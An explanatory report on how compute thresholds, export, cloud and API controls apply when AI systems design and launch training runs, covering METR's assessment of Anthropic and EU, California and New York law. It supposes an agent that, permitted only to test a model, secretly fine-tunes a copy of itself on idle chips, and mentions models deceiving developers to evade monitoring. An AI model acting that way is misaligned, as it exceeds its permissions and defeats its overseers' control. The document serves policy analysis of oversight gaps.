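# Enforcing Compute and API Controls When AI Systems Run Their Own Training

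## What AI-run training is and where it can be controlled

In AI-run training, an AI system does most of the designing, launching and supervising of another AI model's training, with or without a person's approval. The practice is new and still partial. In 2025, language models began running code themselves instead of only suggesting it for an engineer to copy. By autumn 2026, the largest developers were using them to write most new code, set up experiments and complete some research tasks from a short request.

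Governments and companies steer AI development largely through compute, meaning the computing power that trains or runs a model and the chips that supply it. Export rules limit who may buy the chips, some laws impose duties on models above a set amount of training compute, cloud companies check their customers, and developers monitor how people use their models. These controls were designed mostly with human developers in mind, such as a company that decides to train a model, buys or rents the machines, and answers for the result. How well the controls work when software makes some of those decisions depends on which part of the work the software does and whose machines it uses.

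### How developers make a model

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. A training run is one continuous process that sets or changes these weights. Its size is the number of FLOP it takes, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point.

Pre-training comes first and is usually the largest run. The model learns to predict the next fragment of text (a token) across trillions of tokens. After each batch, the chips calculate how much to adjust every weight and share the results with one another, so thousands of them must stay synchronized over very fast links for weeks. A common rule of thumb is that training takes 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens would therefore need 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An Nvidia H100, the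 industry's usual yardstick, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second in practice, so the run would take about 17 days on 10,000 H100s and nearly sixty years on a single server with eight.

Post-training is any training that follows pretraining. It includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the weights are adjusted to favour what scored well. Fine-tuning can take very little compute. Training the same model on another 100 million tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about forty minutes on 64 chips. Reinforcement learning can take much more, but much of its chip time is spent generating attempts, which separate groups of machines can do without constant contact.

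Running the finished model is called inference. It takes roughly 2 × N FLOP per token, where N is the number of parameters, and fits on one or a few servers. Copies of the model do not need to communicate, so a thousand research agents use hardware in the same way as a thousand ordinary inference jobs. Experiments are small training runs that test a change before it is used in a large run. Each needs modest compute, but there are very many of them.

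### Which steps AI systems now do

One turn of the development cycle starts when somebody has an idea, such as a different mix of training data. Somebody writes the code, tries the change in small runs, adds it to a large run if the small ones look promising, and evaluates the resulting model.

AI has advanced furthest in writing code. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) cite statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. Anthropic also reports that the amount of code merged per engineer per day was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the real gain, since lines of code measure only quantity.

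Small experiments have followed, since most of the work in them is coding. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports an Anthropic researcher as saying that coding up a single idea used to take a day or two, so some experiments never happened, and that people now try far more of them with AI help. Evaluation is moving the same way. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying that he barely looks at raw code any more and that his colleagues increasingly depend on the models even to see what is going on.

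Humans still come up with most of the ideas and mostly judge which ones deserve a large run. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions from unpublished papers and had the papers' authors grade the results. The agents managed the engineering but did badly at choosing hypotheses and recognising that an approach had failed. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calls this a spectacular failure. That is strong language for two case studies, but the pattern fits what insiders report. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), AI working entirely on its own at Anthropic cannot yet add anything major to the most important stages of model training, though researchers there see "signs of life".

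### Three cases

Who gave the order, and on whose machines, matters more for enforcement than how clever the system is.

In the in-house case, a developer's models work on its own machines. For example, an Anthropic researcher might ask Claude, the company's model, whether a new data mix helps. Claude then writes the code, launches a dozen small training runs on the company's cluster and reports back. Outsiders may never have seen the model doing this work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models, whose training runs were completed between July and October 2026, among those behind the company's recent gains. Rules that apply only once a model reaches the public would not cover any of that work.

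In the customer case, a customer's agents train models on rented machines or through an API, the interface that lets outside software send requests to a model hosted by its developer. Suppose a small firm gives an agent a budget and the goal of answering its clients' tax questions better. The agent rents 64 chips by the hour, downloads an open-weight model (one that anyone can run without its developer's involvement), fine-tunes it and returns the machines the same morning.

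In the unauthorised case, agents act outside their permission. For example, an agent permitted only to test a model might use idle chips on the same cluster to fine-tune a copy of itself. The hardware and building can be the same as in the in-house case. Because this case is defined by permission, either of the other two can turn into it partway through a job.

### How far automation has gone

Anthropic publishes the most direct measure, an index of how much of its research and development AI does. The index rates tasks on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, and by its count Claude "leads" 26% of the work as of August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Bodkin and colleagues define leading as completing most of a task end to end from a high-level request, while a human supervises, corrects course and approves the output. Over 90% of the work is rated "AI collaborates" or higher.

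The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is steep, but the figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic used its own models to do the rating. The index covers research tasks, which include much besides training runs, so it doesn't show how many runs Claude launched. A person can also approve work without understanding it, which is Bodkin and colleagues' main complaint. That is a problem for enforcement, because an inspector would look for a responsible human's signature.

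The other main piece of evidence is a nearly independent assessment by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They did not try the unreleased models and, according to Brinsa, did not ask to.

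METR concludes that Anthropic is likely improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. Most but not all of the team held this view. thezvi quotes the conclusion at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then builds better AI.)

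The judgement rests on a composite benchmark score, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa notes that it covers the uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed also give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well. The ratio falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Slow progress at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later rise look steeper than it was.

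The share of the speed-up due to AI is even less certain. METR guesses about 80%, with substantial uncertainty, and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. One interviewee named hiring as probably the biggest factor. Staff polled on Slack said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

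METR is confident about one cause that it rules out, faster growth in training compute. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter whose author works at OpenAI, objects that training compute is not the only kind that counts. Coding, experiment design, synthetic data and analysis all run on inference, and every leading company has expanded inference enormously since the baseline period. The objection seems right, and it does not contradict METR, since a large bill for inference is simply what heavy use of AI in research looks like. It does mean that a regulator who watches only the big training runs would be watching the part that did not speed up. (Whether compute in general still limits research is a separate dispute.)

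The same newsletter distinguishes weak recursion, where a technology is an input to making more of itself, from strong recursion, where it plans and builds its successor alone. It finds plenty of evidence for weak recursion at Anthropic and almost none for strong recursion. Salvaggio makes the related point that the benchmarks consist of tasks a machine can mark right or wrong, the kind recent training methods optimise for. He also notes the timing, days before Anthropic's planned stock-market listing, and calls the assessment commissioned. METR took no payment for it, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, in effect usage credit.

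Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says the company redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, concedes in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this makes METR's work harder to check. He defends the redactions by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster. That may be true, but readers have to trust METR, whose access depends on the company's goodwill. The part of the exercise closest to a compute audit was a planned check of how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped it midway through.

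Anthropic's voluntary statements are not a safe substitute. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. The private version of the same document had a central estimate just below 2, Brinsa writes, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's conclusion that the public text understated the acceleration. By November, Anthropic had written in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says she believes the company has already crossed that threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted text.

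Readers can be moderately confident in the doubling for gradable tasks at one company. There is less evidence of fully AI-run training, and METR mostly describes people working much faster with AI help.

### Four points of control

Compute appeals to regulators because it is easier to track and control than data and algorithms, which are free to copy and easy to carry. Chips are physical objects that officials can count. A handful of firms design and manufacture the advanced ones, and a large training run needs thousands of them in buildings that draw megawatts of power. As a result, there are four places where someone other than the person or agent doing the training can intervene.

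| Point of control | Who holds it | What they can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | A few designers and manufacturers, and the governments that license exports | Sales, shipments, quantities |
| Data centres | Owners and operators | Power draw, network traffic, how hard the chips are working |
| Rented compute | Compute providers | The account, the payment, the size and length of a job |
| API | The developer that holds the model | Each request and each answer |

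The customer's agent in the tax example passes through the first three control points, and through the fourth if it runs on a model behind an API. A developer working in-house is its own provider and API operator, so the last two rows give an outsider no control, leaving only the chips the developer bought and the building that houses them. None of the four holders can tell from a chip count whether a person or a program gave the order.

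A control at any of these points can fail in three separate ways: no one detects the breach, no one can attribute it to an accountable person or company, or no one can stop it before it has its effect. Success at one of these tasks implies little about the others. A cloud provider can close an account in a minute without knowing what the account was training. A developer may know that people are fine-tuning its open-weight model in breach of the licence, but it cannot recall the weights.

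The main difficulty in controlling AI-run training depends on the case. When a company runs the training in-house, attribution is easy because it owns the model, the machines and the result, but nobody outside sees a breach. When a customer's agents run it, the provider has a name on the account, but that person may have set a goal without ever learning that the agents started a training run to meet it. An agent acting outside its permission raises all these problems at once. However, the owner of the machines then has a strong motive to find the agent, unlike a company that breaks a rule for its own benefit.

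## Legal compute thresholds and what they count

Lawmakers who want to regulate only the most powerful AI models have to identify them before anyone has tested them. Several use training compute, which a developer can estimate in advance and which tends to rise with capability. They set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties or prohibitions apply. How much AI-run training a threshold covers depends on which operations the law counts toward the total.

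### Estimating training compute

Training compute is usually estimated with the rule of thumb C = 6ND, where C is the total FLOP, N is the number of parameters (also called weights), and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working back from the error to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. If a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, N is the number it uses.

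Training a model with 120 billion parameters on 13 trillion tokens takes 6 × (1.2 × 10¹¹) × (1.3 × 10¹³) = 9.36 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under 10²⁵.

A developer can also estimate compute from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved. An H100 peaks at about 989 trillion operations a second, so at 40% of peak, 20,000 of them would finish this run in about two weeks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow either method, with an error margin of 30%. That permits estimates for this run from 6.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, so an honest estimate can fall on the wrong side of the threshold.

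### Where the thresholds lie

The EU AI Act sets its main threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. Above it, the law presumes that a general-purpose model matches the most advanced ones and poses "systemic risk". Its provider (the company that develops and markets the model, not one that rents out chips) must then evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. The provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A lower figure of 10²³ FLOP helps decide which models count as general-purpose.

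From October 2023 to January 2025, the United States had a federal threshold. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it. The order had no detailed rules for adding up a model's compute, and the Commerce Department never finalised its proposed quarterly reporting rule. Congress has not replaced the order. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, notes that several bipartisan bills would impose duties on developers but that none has become law.

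The figure of 10²⁶ remains in state law, in both California's *SB 53* (2025) and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York's original version also required compute costs above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The legislature then replaced most of the text with the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which copies California's definition of a frontier model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

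| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Order 14110 (revoked) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts | Counts | No rule |
| Synthetic data | Counts unless public | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No rule |
| Developer's later fine-tuning | Counts | Counts | Counts | No rule |
| Abandoned experiments | Exempt if only humans learn from them | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No rule |
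| First filing or publication | Within two weeks of crossing, or of knowing it will happen | Published safety framework | Disclosure statement before development | Continuing reports |

The EU column is based on the guidelines, which are not binding but which the Commission will use in enforcement. Under them, a provider generally counts all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes compute used to generate synthetic data (training material produced by a model), unless the data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. A developer that merges the weights of several models must add up the training compute of all of them.

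A model's compute total excludes evaluations, the training of reward models (which grade attempts in reinforcement learning), and the training of the parent model in distillation, where one model learns from another's outputs. The distillation exemption could matter a good deal for in-house work, because a company could train a very large model, keep it for its own research, and sell only a smaller one that learned from it. The smaller model's total would include the compute used to generate the training outputs, but not the compute used to train the large model.

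California and New York count the compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. That total presumably includes the compute a model uses to generate attempts during reinforcement learning. It is less clear whether it includes the compute a separate model used to write text for pre-training.

The reporting duties differ more than the counting rules. In the EU, a provider must estimate a model's total training compute before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. If not, it must keep tracking the total for as long as it develops the model.

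California does not require companies to give notice when a model crosses the state's compute threshold. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model intending to use more than 10²⁶ operations, but its transparency report is due only when it makes the model available to others. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months.

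New York requires much the same, but companies above the revenue threshold must also file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident in New York and 15 days in California. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the deadline in both states is 24 hours.

### A thousand experiments and one long run

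Suppose a company uses an AI system internally to improve the 120-billion-parameter model above. To compare methods, the system trains a thousand separate one-billion-parameter models, each taking 10²¹ FLOP, or about eleven hours on 64 H100s. It uses the results to pick a method and starts a long post-training run. The large model generates a trillion tokens of attempts, using 2N FLOP per token, then trains on the best quarter.

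| Stage | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 9.36 × 10²⁴ | 9.36 × 10²⁴ |
| Generating attempts | 0.24 × 10²⁴ | 9.60 × 10²⁴ |
| Training on the best quarter | 0.18 × 10²⁴ | 9.78 × 10²⁴ |
| A thousand experiments | 1.00 × 10²⁴ | 10.78 × 10²⁴ |

In the EU, the compute in the first three rows counts and leaves the model just below the threshold, so whether it crosses depends on whether the experiments count too. The European Commission exempts compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", and gives exploratory research as an example. The experiments would be exempt if a researcher had read the thousand results and chosen the method. Because an AI system did both here, no exemption applies on the literal wording, and the model crosses the threshold.

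A developer would object that the Commission wanted to separate insight from ingredients, not people from machines. This has some force, since it is odd for identical experiments to count or not depending on who reads the results. The developer might add that a supervisor who read the AI's summary also learnt the lesson, but the AI used the results too, which is hard to square with the word "only". The literal reading seems better for now, but the Commission has said that its list of exemptions may change, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

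The compute used in some experiments would count toward the threshold regardless of who learned from them. If the AI system averaged the weights of a few experimental models into the final model, or trained the final model on private data that the experimental models had generated, the compute used in those experiments would have contributed directly to the final model.

The result would probably be different under California and New York law. If every number in the table were ten times larger, the first three rows would total 9.78 × 10²⁵, just below the states' threshold. The experiments don't add to that total, because they are neither part of the original run nor modifications of the model.

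The provider does this addition in the EU, and the developer does it in the two states. Neither the AI system nor a company that rents out chips has any duty to do it. Deciding which runs contributed to which model is harder than the addition itself, particularly when an AI system has launched hundreds of runs at once for several purposes. The developer makes that judgement from its own logs. California seems to have anticipated this problem. Its Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027, and must consider whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered.

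### When no person chose to start a run

None of these laws holds an AI system responsible. In the EU, the duties fall on the provider, which must be a person, company, public authority or other body. The European Commission treats all later development by the provider, or on its behalf, as part of the same model's lifecycle. If an in-house agent starts a run with the company's credentials, the company must include its compute in the model's total, even if no employee was supervising the run.

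In California and New York, the duties fall on a "person" who has trained a frontier model or initiated its training. New York's definition of a person covers individuals, companies and other non-governmental organisations, but not software. A company whose agent starts a run should still count as having "initiated" it, because the company supplied the machines, the access and the goal. The company might argue otherwise, but if that argument succeeded, any developer could escape the law by automating the launch.

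The harder problem is when these laws start to apply. Both states cover a developer early if it *intends* to use more than 10²⁶ operations. But if the staff budget for half that amount and an agent keeps extending the run, nobody intends to cross the threshold, and the company becomes a frontier developer only after crossing it. The EU has a similar weakness, because its two-week period can start before a model crosses the EU threshold only if somebody knows that it will.

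These laws impose little responsibility in the customer case. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. The small tax firm whose agent fine-tuned an open-weight model used about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. If training the original model took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the firm could use over 30,000 times as much compute before reaching that threshold. The Commission deliberately set the threshold high to spare businesses that adapt existing models. Ordinary law still applies to any harm the firm causes, and New York's act expressly preserves duties and remedies under other laws.

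Unauthorised training is the most awkward case. If an agent secretly fine-tunes a copy of itself on its developer's idle chips, and the developer finds and deletes the copy, the run probably adds nothing to any compute total, because it contributed nothing to a model on the market. Under California's law, unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. It is also a critical safety incident if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. New York uses the same definitions, so a developer that judged the risk unchanged would not have to report the run to either state.

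New York also lets large developers argue that another "person, entity, or factor" was responsible for a harm. A company may one day argue that its own agent was such a factor. Even if a court agreed, this would not excuse a failure to report, because the clause concerns blame for the harm.

### Models used only inside the company

A model may do its most important work before release, as with the unreleased models behind Anthropic's recent gains. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how the EU, California and New York regulate such models, and finds rules with unclear scope, assessments that fall behind as systems change, and regulators who cannot see which systems exist.

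Kwon and Casper are fairly optimistic about the scope of the EU AI Act. The Act's duties for general-purpose models depend on "placing on the market", but one of its recitals (the explanatory passages before the articles) extends that phrase to a model built into a system that its developer puts into service. They infer that the Act covers most models in operational use inside companies, because developers connect them to tools and other systems.

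The European Commission takes a narrower view in its FAQ. Internal use counts when the process is essential to providing a product or service to others, or when it affects people's rights. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A regulator could call a model that writes its successor's training code essential to the next product, while the company could call it research. Kwon and Casper's reading is possible but less certain than they suggest.

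The American position is clearer. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts and found that "deploy" could usually mean more than public or commercial release. California and New York ruled out that reading by defining deployment as making a model available to a third party, but both states explicitly regulate internal use. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

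As Kwon and Casper object, neither state defines "extensively", but the word appears only in the requirement to describe how the company reviews decisions to use a model extensively inside the company. It doesn't limit the duty to manage internal risks or the regular summaries to the state. A more serious weakness is that the company summarises "any assessment" it has made, and the clause sets no standard for what an assessment must contain.

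The statutes do less to prevent the problem of outdated assessments. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a system in January and then fine-tunes it every day through February. Each change looks minor, so none triggers a new disclosure, but together they may alter the system considerably. Both states let the company decide what counts as a substantial modification. The EU's voluntary code of practice asks for a new assessment when a provider has reason to think its safety case no longer holds, but this also relies on the provider's judgement.

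The summaries also don't have to be quarterly. In California, a developer can choose another "reasonable schedule" by telling the state in writing, while in New York the regulator has to agree. Even if reports come every three months, the thousand experiments and the long run described above could begin and end between two reports.

Kwon and Casper write that a regulator needs to know a model's compute to establish that the law applies, but cannot demand the figure until it has established that. They credit New York's disclosure statement with solving part of this problem. Under the New York State Assembly text, the statement must include the company's name, addresses, major owners and contacts, but nothing about its models or training runs. It would help with a company that has no public product, but would give the state little new information about the best-known developers.

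Regulators in the EU, California and New York get less detail about models that developers use only internally. In the EU, the code requires signatories to submit a detailed model report only when they put a model on the market. California and New York receive summaries without the underlying data, and Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in either state's law for checking those summaries independently.

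New York is better placed to fix gaps in its law because its new office can make rules to implement the act and can consider further reporting requirements. The office could define "extensively" or ask for a list of internal models without waiting for the legislature. California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to lawmakers.

Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on what a system does or on its total inference compute. The first fits the risk better but depends on the company's own account of its work. An inference compute threshold would be harder to game, though they concede that it may not track risk directly.

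## How automated research changes the value of a compute limit

Compute thresholds rely on a link between training compute and capability that keeps changing. Researchers find better model designs, training methods and data, so the same capability takes less training compute each year. This is called algorithmic progress, and it is usually expressed as the yearly rate of that fall. At 3x a year, a model that takes 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP today would take 3 × 10²⁵ next year and 10²⁵ the year after. A legal threshold between those figures would stop covering the model, even if nobody broke or amended the law. AI systems that do research could make this happen sooner, unless research itself runs short of compute.

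### What the estimates measure

Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from about 3x to 60x a year, largely because they measure different things. The 3x figure comes from 2024 work on pre-training by Ho and colleagues, as reported by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). It describes how much less compute a model needs each year to predict text equally well, and it excludes post-training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites two similar figures as reassurance: a guess of about 4x from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and an estimate of about 3x from the prices of open-weight models. The price-based estimate concerns the cost of running models, not training them, which weakens the agreement.

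*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) measures capability by the length of task a model can complete, so its estimate includes the effects of post-training. The central estimate is about 3.5x a year, but the 95% confidence interval is roughly 2x to 37x.

The 6x figure is based on benchmark scores. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) takes it from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models on a common capability scale. One of the methods in the 2025 paper groups models with similar scores, selects those that used less compute than any earlier model in the group, and fits a line through these models. It can fit a line to as few as three models, so one unusual model can change the result substantially.

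The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit whose staff have proposed an international halt to dangerous AI development. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how fast compute needs fall for a capability that some model has already reached. The median across capability levels is 16x per year. The author expects about 20x for the coming year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x. A commenter on the original post called the result an overestimate, partly because developers tune later models more closely to the benchmarks.

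Of these estimates, catch-up progress comes closest to showing a regulator when someone else could build today's leading model with compute below the threshold. It is probably faster than progress at the frontier, since a follower can copy published methods or train on the leader's outputs. But it is also the least certain estimate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change existing figures by nearly a factor of ten, and that much of the gain may come from better data instead of new algorithms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2x to 6x, which seems a sensible range for planning as long as planners don't treat 6x as a ceiling.

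### How fast a threshold decays

If compute needs fall g-fold a year, a model that takes C FLOP to train today will take C/gᵗ after t years. The requirement falls to a tenth when gᵗ = 10, or t = ln 10 / ln g. The table shows when a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, the figure in California's and New York's laws, would drop below the EU's 10²⁵. The last column uses the 64 rented H100s of the tax firm's agent, which could perform about 8 × 10²³ FLOP in a year.

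| Yearly fall in compute needs | Years until below 10²⁵ FLOP | The same, if progress runs twice as fast | Years until 64 H100s could train it in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 2.1 | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| 6x | 1.3 | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| 16x | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| 60x | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

If the pace of research doubles, two years of progress happen in one, so the annual factor g becomes g² and every waiting time halves. METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before makes the double-pace column worth taking seriously, although METR measured benchmark scores, not compute needs. If g is 6 and the pace doubles, a threshold that takes a legislature eight months to amend would be off by a factor of ten by the time it is amended.

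A fixed compute threshold will still cover the leading developers. The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models is growing about 5x a year and that the largest runs have likely exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. But the threshold will stop tracking a particular level of capability. If lawmakers chose 10²⁶ FLOP because models trained with that much compute looked dangerous, developers will soon be able to train equally dangerous models with less. Lowering the threshold every year would fix this, but it would also bring many more developers under the rules, eventually including ordinary businesses such as tax firms.

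The table may also be too pessimistic about a world that actually capped compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it measures to two innovations whose benefits grow with scale: the switch from an older network design to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and training data. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that what looks like a stream of new inventions could be one old invention yielding larger gains as companies use more compute. Without growth in compute, the gains would have been much smaller.

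In an extreme version from Cunningham and colleagues, capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. With A and T both at 10, capability is 100. Doubling A alone leaves it at 100, because there isn't enough compute to exploit the better algorithms. Doubling T as well raises it to 400. If real progress were anything like this, a cap on single runs would slow algorithmic progress too, and the threshold would last longer than any of the estimates suggest.

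The paper also gives a good reason not to rely on this. Developers may have found methods suited to large scale because they were scaling up. Under a compute cap, they would look for methods suited to small runs, as university labs already do, and AI systems working with fixed compute could be given the same task.

### Whether research needs compute of its own

Faster research shortens these times only if a lack of ideas is what limits progress. The opposing argument is that new training methods have to be tested, and testing takes chips. On this view, a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish. OpenAI's use of compute suggests that experiments matter a lot. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of the company's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and the other 90% went to experiments.

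Economists frame the dispute with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily one input can replace another. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ percent. Above 1 the two inputs are substitutes, and below 1 they are complements. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine them in a standard production function:

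F(K, L) = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here F is effective research effort, K is compute for research, L is research labour (human or AI), and γ is the weight on compute. If γ is one half, the function becomes (½√K + ½√L)² when σ = 2 and 1/(½/K + ½/L) when σ = 0.5. With one unit of each input to start, F is 1 in both cases. Suppose AI then multiplies research labour by 100.

| | σ = 2 (substitutes) | σ = 0.5 (complements) |
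|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 1 |
| 100 times the labour | 30.3 | 1.98 |
| 100 times the labour, half the compute | 28.7 | 0.995 |

The value of a compute limit depends heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute. When labour and compute are substitutes, automation multiplies research effort thirtyfold, and halving the compute for experiments reduces that effort by only about 5%. When they are complements, no amount of labour can more than double research effort, and halving the compute cancels the whole gain from automation.

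Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily AI companies can substitute compute for research staff, using 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how each company's ratio of research compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. Their basic model gives an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, which makes compute and staff strong substitutes.

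The paper's second model assumes that useful experiments need more compute as frontier training runs get larger. It replaces research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run. This number is research compute divided by the compute of a frontier training run, multiplied by a factor for how well small experiments predict large ones. The resulting estimate is σ = −0.10. In theory σ cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

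The same 27 data points support both sides because compute got much cheaper while frontier-sized experiments got more expensive. Companies moved toward compute as its price fell, which looks like substitution, but they also kept paying for increasingly expensive frontier experiments, which looks as if they needed them.

Neither number deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no separate data on research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. The second model also uses training compute as a control, which puts the same quantity on both sides of the equation and probably accounts for much of its near-perfect fit. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio of research to training compute has changed over time. The idea behind the second model still seems sound, since some methods that work in small models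 fail in large ones, but only the developers can measure how often this happens.

### Whether the research feeds on itself

If AI makes research more productive, and the research makes better AI, progress could accelerate with no extra chips or people. To determine when this would happen, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities: how much algorithmic efficiency improves as research effort grows, how much research effort grows as models become more capable, and how much more capable models become as efficiency improves. This feedback loop sustains itself if the product exceeds 1.

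Cunningham and colleagues set the first quantity at 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, and the third at 6.5, with capability measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the loop to sustain itself, the second must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make research about 15% more productive. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude, over a period in which its models gained about 16 points. That is about 9% a point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4), and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the loop is not currently strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

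That conclusion depends heavily on the 3x estimate. If efficiency improves 6x a year and the other inputs stay the same, the required gain drops to about 9% a point, roughly what the staff survey implies. At 10x, it drops to about 7%. Research effort has probably grown faster than threefold lately, which offsets this error. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The result is better read as "probably not yet" than as a comfortable margin.

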